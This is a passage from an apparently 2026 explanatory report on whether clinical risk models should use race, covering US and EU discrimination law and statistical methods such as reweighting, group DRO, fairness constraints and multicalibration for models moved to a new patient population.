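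David Kent and Sharad Goel worked on both GUIDE and the net benefit study, so the two are not independent. But the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) also concluded that including race can be beneficial, neutral or harmful, and that the best approach will probably differ between algorithms. GUIDE reflects American history and law, and its panel expected other countries to need different advice.

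### Where removal stands in late 2026

Changes to clinical tools in the United States now usually remove race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. A physician in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) says that using PREVENT was the exception before March 2026 and is now the rule. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* reports that the World Health Organization and the American professional bodies for paediatrics and obstetrics advise against race-adjusted thresholds for anaemia. The Philadelphia health systems have also removed race from lung function tests and a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean.

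Progress has been uneven even for kidney function, where health systems have adopted the 2021 race-free equation at different rates, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for decisions about medication. A hospital could therefore use one equation to diagnose kidney disease and another to choose a dose.

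Other tools have changed more slowly. AONL's undated summary *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change* reports that University of Pittsburgh researchers identified at least 40 clinical algorithms that still adjust for race. A coalition in New York had removed race from one of its three priority algorithms across seven health systems by the end of 2023, according to the NYC Health Department. Five of the eight institutions there that chose to work on lung function tests were still planning the change in 2024, the Digital Medicine Society found. According to the California Health Care Foundation, change is slow because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process, and none of them can change a tool everywhere.

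### Deciding whether a particular model should use race

Whether race belongs in a model depends heavily on whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy. Ladin and colleagues suggest checking whether the likely error runs in the same direction as the recorded difference. When a group has poor access to care, doctors usually diagnose fewer of its illnesses. If Black patients nevertheless have more recorded diabetes, missed diagnoses cannot explain the difference, and the true difference may be larger. The emergency data fail this test, because biased decisions by doctors could have produced the lower admission rates for Black patients.

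It also matters whether a higher score leads to more care or less. The old kidney adjustment raised Black patients' estimates of kidney function and kept some of them off the waiting list, while the race term in the breast cancer model raises Black women's scores, so they are offered more screening. More screening can also do harm by leading to unnecessary biopsies, so accuracy should come first when patients can have any test they want. If places are scarce, a hospital should work out who would gain and lose a place under each version of the model.

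Finally, the effect of race needs to be stable across sites. None of the breast cancer, colorectal cancer or emergency admission studies described here tested its race adjustment in a separate population, so even the strongest supports using race only where conditions are similar to those in the study.

For the hospital considering a readmission model, the main problem with the label is that recorded returns leave out people who could not get care. Suppose this happens more often to Black patients. If the model's race term still raises their scores, their true risk is probably at least that high where the model was trained, and leaving race out could deny them nurse visits. If the term lowers their scores, the hospital should check whether patients who did not return were well or could not get care before using the term to reduce Black patients' follow-up.

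## What discrimination law allows and requires

A hospital risks a claim of disparate treatment if it uses race in a readmission model, but it can also risk a claim of disparate impact if it leaves race out. In the United States, the risk of a disparate impact claim has shrunk since July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate impact liability under its main rules on race discrimination. Hospitals must still look for discrimination in many of their prediction tools, but developers will soon have to tell them less about how those tools work.

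### One model and two kinds of claim

In the earlier example, two subgroups had the same recorded features but risks of 10% and 20%. Suppose these are racial groups of 900 and 100 patients, and the hospital sends a nurse to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%.

| | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the larger group | 10% | 11% |
| Prediction for the smaller group | 20% | 11% |
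| Patients who get a nurse | All 100 in the smaller group | Nobody |
| Larger group: returned without a nurse's help | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Smaller group: returned without a nurse's help | None | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Likely claim | Disparate treatment of the larger group | Disparate impact on the smaller group |

If the model uses race, patients with otherwise identical records get different care because of their race, which is disparate treatment even though every prediction is correct. The hospital can apply one rule to everyone by leaving race out, but then patients in the smaller group are twice as likely to go home without help and later return.

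A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. CHLPI's *Administration Takes New Approach to Non-Discrimination Laws That Could Weaken Protections* (2025), a newsletter from a Harvard health law centre, gives the example of a police department that promotes officers only by multiple-choice exam. The city can be liable if the exam produces racially unequal results and there are equally valid ways to judge competence. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991. In other fields, whether people can bring them depends on each statute's wording and how courts have interpreted it.

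An organization can try to justify a practice even if it burdens groups unequally. The hospital might argue that no better model exists without race. A patient might reply that recording whether people have a regular doctor would have found the same high-risk patients. If so, using the new feature reduces the risk of both kinds of discrimination claim. But if only race corrects the underestimate, the hospital has to choose which kind of claim to risk.

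The conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates creates a similar problem. If a tool equalizes one across groups, a difference in the other can remain, and La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) point out in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that someone could plausibly call either difference unfair. They want regulators to specify which errors count as discrimination, since a ban on discriminatory tools assumes that a nondiscriminatory design is available.

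### Input, design and testing

The legal risk also depends on where in the process the hospital or developer uses race.

| Use of race | Example | Does race change the care of patients with identical records? | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an input | The model adds points for race | Yes | High |
| To set separate thresholds | The hospital flags one group at 12% and another at 15% | Yes | High |
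| In training only | The developer gives more weight to an under-represented group, but the finished model does not use race | No | Lower |
| In testing only | The hospital compares sensitivity between groups | No | Lowest |

This ranking follows from the definition of disparate treatment. The federal health care rules do not state these distinctions, and the training case is the least certain. A developer who reweights data so that the model predicts accurately for a small group has a good explanation for doing so, but adjusting the model until it flags equal shares of each group is closer to the "racial balancing" that HHS now criticizes.

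### The federal rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS applied it to prediction models in a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The official text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has three parts:

- **The prohibition.** A hospital must not discriminate on any of those grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
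- **The duty to identify.** It has "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to find the tools whose inputs measure any of the listed attributes.
- **The duty to mitigate.** For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use in its own programs.

The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025. The regulation covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it applies to a LACE score calculated on paper as well as to a neural network. It does not cover tools for billing, scheduling or managing buildings, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024).

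A hospital that removes race from a readmission model still has the second and third duties if the model uses age or sex. LACE uses none of the three, so those attributes do not trigger the duties, but the general prohibition still applies. Crowell & Moring add that a hospital does not have to obtain a developer's training data, but should consult the developer or public sources if it knows or should know that a tool could discriminate.

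La Cava and colleagues think the duties target the wrong tools. The well-known algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need did not use race as an input, and neither did chest X-ray models that performed worse for underserved groups. They would start with tools that predict outcomes already known to differ between groups. They also worry that hospitals will prefer models without sensitive attributes because they require less paperwork, even when leaving those attributes out makes performance worse, as leaving out race did for the breast cancer model.

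The HHS Office for Civil Rights gave the most detailed official advice on "reasonable efforts" in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The letter suggests asking vendors about a tool's inputs, checking whether its output changes with race, sex or age, letting staff override it, and auditing its performance in real use, but it doesn't require any particular step. The office would expect more from a large hospital than from a small practice. It regards using race as "more suspect" than using age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation.

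In one of the letter's examples, a hospital using the old kidney equation could replace it, or keep it and make sure that Black patients do not get fewer referrals or transplant places as a result. The previous administration issued the letter shortly before leaving office, and HHS can change such guidance without formal rulemaking. The letter is therefore a good list of precautions but weak evidence of what HHS would require today.

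Compliance may also take far more work than HHS expected. La Cava and colleagues report that HHS's cost estimate allowed one hour to review all of an organization's tools, while experts had needed ten months to review a kidney equation with two variables. The 2024 regulation also covers combinations of attributes. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital into 270 groups by race, sex, age and language. Only about 65% of the four-way groups were large enough to distinguish a prevalence of 20% from one of 50%, and only 20% were large enough to distinguish 40% from 50%.

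### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. For decades, federal regulations applied it to unintentional effects (disparate impact) as well as intentional discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect.

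HHS removed three provisions from its regulations, according to a summary by LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people. The first prohibited criteria that had the effect of discriminating by race. The second required organizations that had discriminated in the past to take action to overcome the effects. The third let an organization give special consideration to race so that its benefits reached groups it had not served adequately.

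The third provision is gone, so a hospital that follows the GUIDE panel's advice and uses race in a model to reduce disparities when it rations help can no longer cite that provision in its defence. The section 1557 regulations still allow voluntary steps to overcome limited participation by a group, but only "nondiscriminatory" ones, and HHS would probably not now accept a points bonus for race as one of these.

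Patients cannot sue under Title VI's disparate impact rules, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce them. They might be able to sue under section 1557 instead. In *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, people with HIV argued that their insurance plan harmed them disproportionately by requiring them to use mail-order pharmacies. CHLPI notes that the Supreme Court dismissed the case, which left open whether section 1557 allows disparate impact claims. The answer may differ by attribute, because section 1557 relies on separate statutes for race, sex, age and disability. A claim about race looks especially weak, since section 1557 relies on Title VI for race.

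### Whether HHS still enforces the rule on tools

The regulation on clinical tools is still in force. The July change applied only to Title VI, as LeadingAge points out. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi voided only the parts of the 2024 section 1557 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the rest, including the protections based on race, age, disability and other aspects of sex.

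How actively it will do so for prediction models is less clear. In September 2026 the department's civil rights office announced that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and section 1557 (*HHS OCR Releases Findings of Civil Rights Investigation*, 2026). So the office does enforce section 1557, but this case concerned student admissions, not clinical tools. Under the executive order, agencies must also give disparate impact cases low priority. Individuals can still sue under section 1557, although La Cava and colleagues are unsure how common or effective such suits will be.

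La Cava and colleagues expected the tools rule to last because repealing it would require public notice and comment, which took nearly two years for the original rule. That requirement now seems less reassuring, since HHS changed its Title VI regulations without notice and comment.

### The case for and against the change

Supporters of the change argue that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old regulations went beyond the statute. The Department of Justice also raises constitutional objections. HHS argues that the old regulations pushed organizations towards decisions based on race, and says the old test caused confusion and increased compliance costs. Paula Stannard, the director of its civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

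Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law, disputes the legal argument. The statute prohibits "discrimination" and does not include the word "intentional", and the Johnson administration's first regulations, written soon after Congress passed it, also covered harmful effects. She says the disparate impact test encouraged hospitals to provide interpreters and place services in neglected areas. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, says discriminatory effects in health care will now be harder to identify and remedy. Both object that the Justice Department gave the public no chance to comment.

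Both sides have a point about prediction models. A hospital that feared an investigation could easily flag the same share of patients in each racial group, which would usually require separate thresholds and could send nurses to people who need them less. But the old test did not require equal shares, because a hospital could justify a difference. The critics' point about proof seems stronger, because developers rarely intend a model to discriminate. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over clinical tools to concern disparate impact. An algorithm that underestimates Black patients' needs because it predicts costs would be very hard to challenge under a rule that requires intent.

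HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that finds a large disparity, records no reason for it and does nothing is therefore in a worse position than one that looks into it. A hospital that decides it is safer not to look for disparities would have little evidence to offer if asked what reasonable efforts it had made.

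### Testing a tool after the population changes

The rule at 45 CFR 92.210 does not explicitly require a hospital to test a model by subgroup or to repeat the test when its patients change. The duty it calls "ongoing" is to identify tools that use the listed attributes. But the duty to mitigate covers the risk from a tool's use in the hospital's own programs, so good results from a younger or mostly White population elsewhere are weak evidence that the hospital has met it. If a merger doubles a hospital's share of patients over 80 and its readmission model uses age, a new test by age group is probably the most convincing way to show reasonable efforts. If the model is LACE, which does not use age, the hospital has the same clinical reason to test but a less specific legal one.

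Developers will soon have to provide less information for such a test. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended population, training data, validation and known limits. A rule called HTI-5, which HHS's health technology office completed in October 2026, ends this requirement on December 28. It also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but the final rule removes 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

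The health technology office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software. The office also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. This makes 45 CFR 92.210 more important, while hospitals lose a source of the information they need to comply with it.

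A hospital can save the existing descriptions before December 28 and write the same disclosures into its contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample contract clauses, a pre-purchase checklist and criteria for keeping race as an input. For a model moving to a new population, the most useful facts to request are the training population's mix of race, sex and age and the number of people in each subgroup who had the outcome.

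### Credit and insurance

American credit law restricts the use of race and sex more than health care law does, and has a special rule for age. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not use race or sex to judge whether an applicant is creditworthy. It may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over. For example, if a lender's data support 30 points for applicants in their fifties, the most favoured age group, and 20 for those aged 62 or over, the lender must give the older applicants at least 30.

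Regulation B also addresses model transfer more directly than the health care rules do. For a scoring system to qualify as statistically sound, the lender must revalidate it periodically. A lender that obtains a system from someone else must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere. The requirement concerns overall predictive ability, so a system could pass and still perform badly for one subgroup.

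Testing by subgroup is harder in lending because Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race or sex. The main exceptions are home loans, for which lenders must request this information, and self-tests of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A credit card company without such data may have to guess race from names and addresses.

In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule on lending discrimination, so lenders need to check the current text before relying on older guidance. Disparate impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

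Insurers in the EU may not charge women and men different prices, even when accurate statistics show that their risks differ. An EU directive had let countries permit such differences when reliable data showed that sex affected risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption because it had no end date and could therefore postpone equal treatment indefinitely. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had to offer new customers the same prices regardless of sex. The ruling did not apply to age.

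A price that ignores sex depends on the mix of customers, just as a group-blind model's predictions depend on the mix of groups. If men's car insurance claims average €600 a year and women's €400, an insurer with equal numbers of each needs €500 per customer to cover them. If men become 80% of its customers, it needs €560 and would lose money at the old price, even though neither group's risk has changed.

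### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems will be used. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. A developer that trained a medical model in Boston and sold it for use in Lisbon would have to consider how patients and care differ between the two cities. The Act classifies credit scoring, emergency triage, and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, along with many AI systems in medical devices.

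These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Checking a system for racial bias requires data on race or ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing this data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so developers can usually test for gaps by sex or age much more easily. When testing relies on consent, the measured gap between ethnic groups can be wrong if patients who consent differ from those who refuse.

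Article 10 of the original Act eases this conflict. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, but only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why they needed it, and not share it with others. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion protects patients, but it makes later checks harder. If the population changes after two years, the developer may have to collect ethnicity data again to find out whether the gap has returned.

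The original permission also covered only developers, although a hospital that uses a model is often the first to have data on the new population. Without such a permission, the hospital needs another exception in data protection law before it can test how the model performs by ethnicity among its own patients. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organizations that use AI systems.

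## Training a model for a population with a different mix

A developer who knows something about the new hospital's patients can use that knowledge before anyone relies on the model. Reweighting requires knowing each subgroup's share of the target population, worst-group training requires only a list of subgroups, and some newer methods give guarantees over a range of shares. On health records and survey data, however, these methods have had difficulty outperforming ordinary training on all the available data. They also mostly address changes in who the patients are, and offer little protection against outcome shift.

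### Reweighting to a known mix

Suppose the larger subgroup makes up 90% of patients in the source and 50% in the target. The developer weights each training patient by their subgroup's target share divided by its source share. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the larger subgroup and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the smaller. In the earlier example with risks of 10% and 20%, reweighting changes the group-blind prediction from 11% to 15%. This is the correct average for the new hospital but is still wrong for each subgroup.

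The price is a loss of precision, because the model now depends heavily on a few people. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 10,000 training patients, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 27,800, so the effective sample size is 3,600. Averages for the target population are about as precise as they would be with 3,600 patients from that population. If the smaller subgroup made up only 2% of the source, the effective sample size would be below 800. A flexible model can also learn chance patterns among the 1,000 patients in the smaller subgroup, since each counts nine times as much as a patient in the larger one.

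Weighting by subgroup shares alone works only if nothing changes within the subgroups. If the older patients at the new hospital are also frailer, the developer needs weights that also depend on features, which require records from that hospital. A wrong forecast of the mix also does harm. If the new hospital turns out to have a 90/10 mix after all, the reweighted model predicts 15% where the correct average is 11%.

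When the new hospital can share its patients' features but not yet their outcomes, the developer can try self-training. A model trained on the source assigns provisional outcomes to the target patients, and a second model learns from both datasets. An and colleagues also train the second model to give the same prediction when they slightly alter a record, and they give more weight to the groups whose predictions change most often. They report high accuracy and fairness in the target on images and tabular data.

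Their proof, however, assumes that people with different outcomes never have the same features. That may be nearly true when a model sorts photographs, but hospitals need a readmission model because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Harmless alterations are also harder to find for a patient record than for a photograph, because deleting a diagnosis can change the risk the record indicates, whereas cropping a photograph rarely changes what it shows.

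### Collecting more data from a subgroup

A developer who expects more older patients, but does not know how many, could collect more data on them. With a fixed budget, each older patient added to the dataset replaces a younger one, so the developer needs to know whether the exchange is worthwhile.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text models on 11 mixes of two subgroups, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples constant. A chest X-ray model detected fluid around the lungs equally well in older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on any from that source. The usual explanations did not reliably predict which subgroups would benefit from more data. Some subgroups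 gained almost nothing even though they were rare in the original training data or the model's accuracy on them was low to begin with.

A better predictor was how differently the model internally represented people from the two subgroups who had the same outcome. Alloula and colleagues measure this separation on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They prove that if it is at most ε, changing the training mix can change a subgroup's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a separation of 0.02 and an overall change of half a percentage point, the limit is 4.5 percentage points. In two large pretrained radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of image or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

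None of these datasets was tabular, and the limit is of little use when overall accuracy changes a lot. In the example with risks of 10% and 20%, the subgroups have identical features and therefore no separation, yet the training mix can still determine whether the group-blind model flags everyone or nobody.

With patient records, the developer can test whether more data on older patients would help by training the model with none, half and all of the available data on them, keeping the total amount of training data constant. If accuracy and calibration for older patients hardly change, the money for data collection is probably better spent on adding patients of any age, or on recording something new, such as walking ability.

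Even when the mix matters, equal shares may not be the best target. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealized model for a large grid of training mixes of four subgroups, defined by the outcome and one other attribute. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the subgroups. The best tenth of all mixes, including many very unequal ones, reached at least 91.8%.

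Pan and colleagues also derived the change in the mix that raises accuracy fastest. In a test on synthetic bird photographs, over-sampling to equal shares left accuracy in the worst subgroup at 37%, while over-sampling to their derived mix raised it to 54%. They chose this starting mix because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so the typical gain is probably smaller. (Their figures for under-sampling to equal shares contain an error, since the average accuracy of 77.7% is lower than the worst subgroup's 83.7%.)

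Balancing subgroups that are partly defined by the outcome distorts risk scores, as selection by outcome did in the earlier example. If half of the training patients returned but only 10% of patients do in practice, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 50% unless the developer converts the scores back.

### Training for the worst-off subgroup

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of prediction error, so large subgroups count for more. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever subgroup has the highest:

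$$\min_\theta\;\max_a\;E\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]$$

θ is the model's parameters and ℓ is the loss. The subgroups' shares do not appear in the formula, so the developer needs only a list of subgroups. If the highest subgroup loss is 0.3, the average loss cannot exceed 0.3 in any mix of those subgroups, provided nothing changes within them.

Group DRO can focus on a subgroup only because its outcomes are the hardest to predict. The two subgroups with identical features have risks of 10% and 20%, so even perfect risk estimates give average squared errors of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The higher-risk subgroup has the larger loss at every shared prediction below 50%, so group DRO minimizes only that subgroup's loss and predicts 20% for everyone. This is 10 points too high for the other subgroup, even if that subgroup makes up 90% of patients. If the developer first subtracts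 these unavoidable errors from each subgroup's loss, the prediction becomes 15%, which is 5 points off for both.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, encountered this problem in health records from Stanford's hospitals. In hospital, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned every patient the death rate of their age group would have a log loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Training for the age group with the highest loss therefore mostly means training for the oldest patients.

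The study covered deaths in hospital, long stays and 30-day readmissions, using three databases. It compared ordinary training on all patients with five versions of group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each subgroup, and choosing the model settings that worked best for the worst-off subgroup. With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training, either overall or for any subgroup defined by race and ethnicity, sex or age. There were no exceptions for readmission, which was studied in 212,140 Stanford patients.

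Applying group DRO to age groups made the mortality models worse at ranking patients and less well calibrated, particularly for younger patients. The version that adjusted the loss for how common the outcome was reduced performance the least. Most of the exceptions were improvements in calibration. For example, balanced sampling roughly halved the mortality model's calibration error for Black patients, from 0.65 percentage points.

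Pfohl and colleagues tested their models on patients from the same databases used for training, so they did not measure performance in a new population. But if only the subgroups' shares change, a method that improves performance for no subgroup in the original population cannot improve average performance in the new one. The results are less informative about small datasets and simple models, because the study mainly used large samples and flexible neural networks.

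*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for tabular data more broadly. The researchers, who later built TableShift, trained and tested more than 340,000 versions of 17 types of model across eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, census income and the diabetes survey. They divided the people in each dataset into four subgroups, usually by race and sex.

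Tree-based models with ordinary training matched or beat the robust and fairness methods on overall accuracy, worst-subgroup accuracy and the gap between subgroups. In three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than group DRO overall and in the worst subgroup. Other methods had higher worst-subgroup accuracy in only two cases, and neither difference was significant.

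This comparison cannot separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the model type. Group DRO requires a model that can be adjusted in small continuous steps, so the researchers used it with simple neural networks. These tend to do worse than trees on tabular data, which alone might explain why the trees did better.

Later evidence has been mixed. TableShift found in 2023 that robust methods did not beat boosted trees when the population changed, and Alloula and colleagues consider it unclear whether giving a poorly served subgroup extra weight reliably helps it. But Pan and colleagues give an example in which group DRO worked better after they adjusted the training mix. Some neural networks can also now compete with boosted trees, namely tabular foundation models, which Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapt with robust training. The 2022 results are therefore weaker evidence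 against worst-group training than they were, but a developer should still compare it with an ordinary boosted-tree model before adopting it.

### Fairness constraints during training

A developer can also require the model to have similar error rates in every subgroup. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when this constraint makes a model more accurate in the target population. Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the best model with equal error rates has 16% for both. If these rates stay the same in the target population, the constrained model is more accurate there when the minority makes up more than 30% of it.

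| | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error, 90/10 mix | Overall error, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 10% | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Equal-error model | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The constraint makes the model worse in a population like the source and better in a balanced one. With R for the ordinary model's error rates and R_equal for the equal-error model's rate, the constraint reduces overall error when the majority's share of the target population is below

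$$\frac{R_{\text{minority}}-R_{\text{equal}}}{R_{\text{minority}}-R_{\text{majority}}}=\frac{30-16}{30-10}=70\%$$

If the developer knows the target mix and has enough data, reweighting should do at least as well as the equal-error constraint, because it directly minimizes error on the target population and the equal-error model is one of the models it can select. The constraint is more attractive when the mix is unknown, because the equal-error model has an overall error of 16% in any mix.

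Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS with logistic regression, an equalized odds constraint and four groups defined by sex and race. They trained on the original mix and built a target population with groups of equal size and the same rate of reoffending as before.

| Accuracy on COMPAS | Original mix | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loose constraint | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Tight constraint | 66.0% | 65.2% |

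The tight constraint lost 0.8 points in the original population and gained 1.8 points in the rebalanced one. The researchers found the same pattern on the Adult dataset.

These experiments met conditions that a real hospital may not. Each group's false negative and false positive rates have to be the same in both populations, and the best model for the target has to satisfy the constraint. In the earlier simulation with prevalences of 50% and 10%, the most accurate model had sensitivities of 84% and 46%, so forcing them to be equal could only have reduced accuracy. The overall frequency of the outcome should also stay the same, but a hospital with more older patients will often have more returns. When patients also change within subgroups, a constraint that works in the source can widen the target's gap, as the equalized odds adjustment did in the cardiac units.

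### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated in many overlapping subgroups at once, which can also protect a model against some changes in the mix that nobody predicted. The developer can apply it to a finished model:

1. List the subgroups, such as women, people over 75 and Black women over 75.
2. Divide the predictions into ranges, such as 20% to 30%.
3. In each subgroup and range, compare the average prediction with the observed rate.
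4. If they differ by more than a tolerance α, shift those predictions by the difference.
5. Repeat until no sufficiently large group exceeds the tolerance.

For example, if women over 75 with scores of 20% to 30% average 24% but 31% of them return, the algorithm adds 7 points to their scores. This can make the average for all women wrong or move some patients into the next range, so the algorithm usually needs more than one pass. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used a tolerance of 1 percentage point and ignored groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting chance patterns. Because the corrections depend on the subgroup, the finished model is group-aware. If race is among the attributes, the hospital faces the legal risks of using race as an input.

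To see why this can help with an unknown mix, let w(X) be how common patients with features X are in the target relative to the source, where X here includes the sensitive attribute. If patients with the same features have the same risk in both places, then

$$E_{\text{target}}[Y-f(X)]=E_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\big]$$

When the mix changes from 90/10 to 50/50, the weight w is 0.56 for the larger subgroup and 5 for the smaller. A model that correctly predicts average rates of 10% in the larger subgroup and 20% in the smaller has an average error of zero in each, so reweighting them leaves its overall average error at zero. Its average prediction in the target population, 15%, is therefore correct, even if its developer did not know the weights. A model calibrated only for the source population as a whole would predict 11%, which is 4 points too low.

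Kim, Kern and colleagues generalized this result in *Universal adaptability* (2022). They showed, as *HappyMap* (2023) explains, that a model multicalibrated for a class of possible weights estimates target averages about as well as the best reweighting in that class. The developer needs no data from the target, whereas, according to *Multi-CATE* (2024), most methods for covariate shift assume that the shift is known when the estimate is made. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that multicalibrated models in later work have matched and often beaten reweighting, overall and within subgroups.

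The protection covers only changes that the chosen subgroups capture. If the new hospital has more patients who cannot walk unaided and the source data don't include walking ability, no subgroup captures the difference. Outcome shift is a more basic problem. In the earlier example, a follow-up programme halved high-score patients' risk, but a model that was perfectly multicalibrated in the source would still predict 40% for them.

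*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the method to outcome shift by defining groups by features and outcomes together. However, these groups have to cover every way the target's mix of features and outcomes could differ from the source's, so the developer would have to know in advance how outcomes might change.

The largest clinical test is probably by Barda and colleagues (2021), who recalibrated two established risk scores, PCE for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures, among members of Clalit, an Israeli health organization. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each dataset contained more than a million people. The subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had to include at least 5,000 people.

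Barda and colleagues tested the result on the 30% of people held out from recalibration, but not at an independent institution. The study therefore measures calibration within one population and does not test the protection against an unknown shift. The minimum subgroup size also means that the method can require a lot of data. At a hospital with 5,000 discharges a year, the only subgroup that large would be the whole patient population.

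Multicalibration has also helped researchers adapt a model when they had no individual records from the people they wanted to predict for. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how, early in the pandemic, a team adjusted a baseline model until it matched the death rates reported for each age and sex group in China. The team had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but doubted the quality of the published figures. The team could use the reported rates to correct the model's average prediction for each age and sex group, but not to check whether it ranked people correctly within those groups.

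### Guarantees over a range of populations

Some methods limit how unfair a model can become in any of a defined set of populations. Shifty, a family of algorithms from 2022, guarantees such a limit when subgroups' shares of the population change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, audit a model against small changes in people's features. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* describes STABLE, a training method that keeps the share of people flagged close to a chosen level as the mix changes.

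| Method | Changes covered | What has to stay the same | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Subgroups' shares | Features and outcomes within each subgroup | None if there is enough data, according to its developers |
| Audit by Ehyaei and colleagues | Limited changes in features among people with the same subgroup and outcome | The share of each combination of subgroup and outcome | None for the audit, but possibly some for a model trained to pass it |
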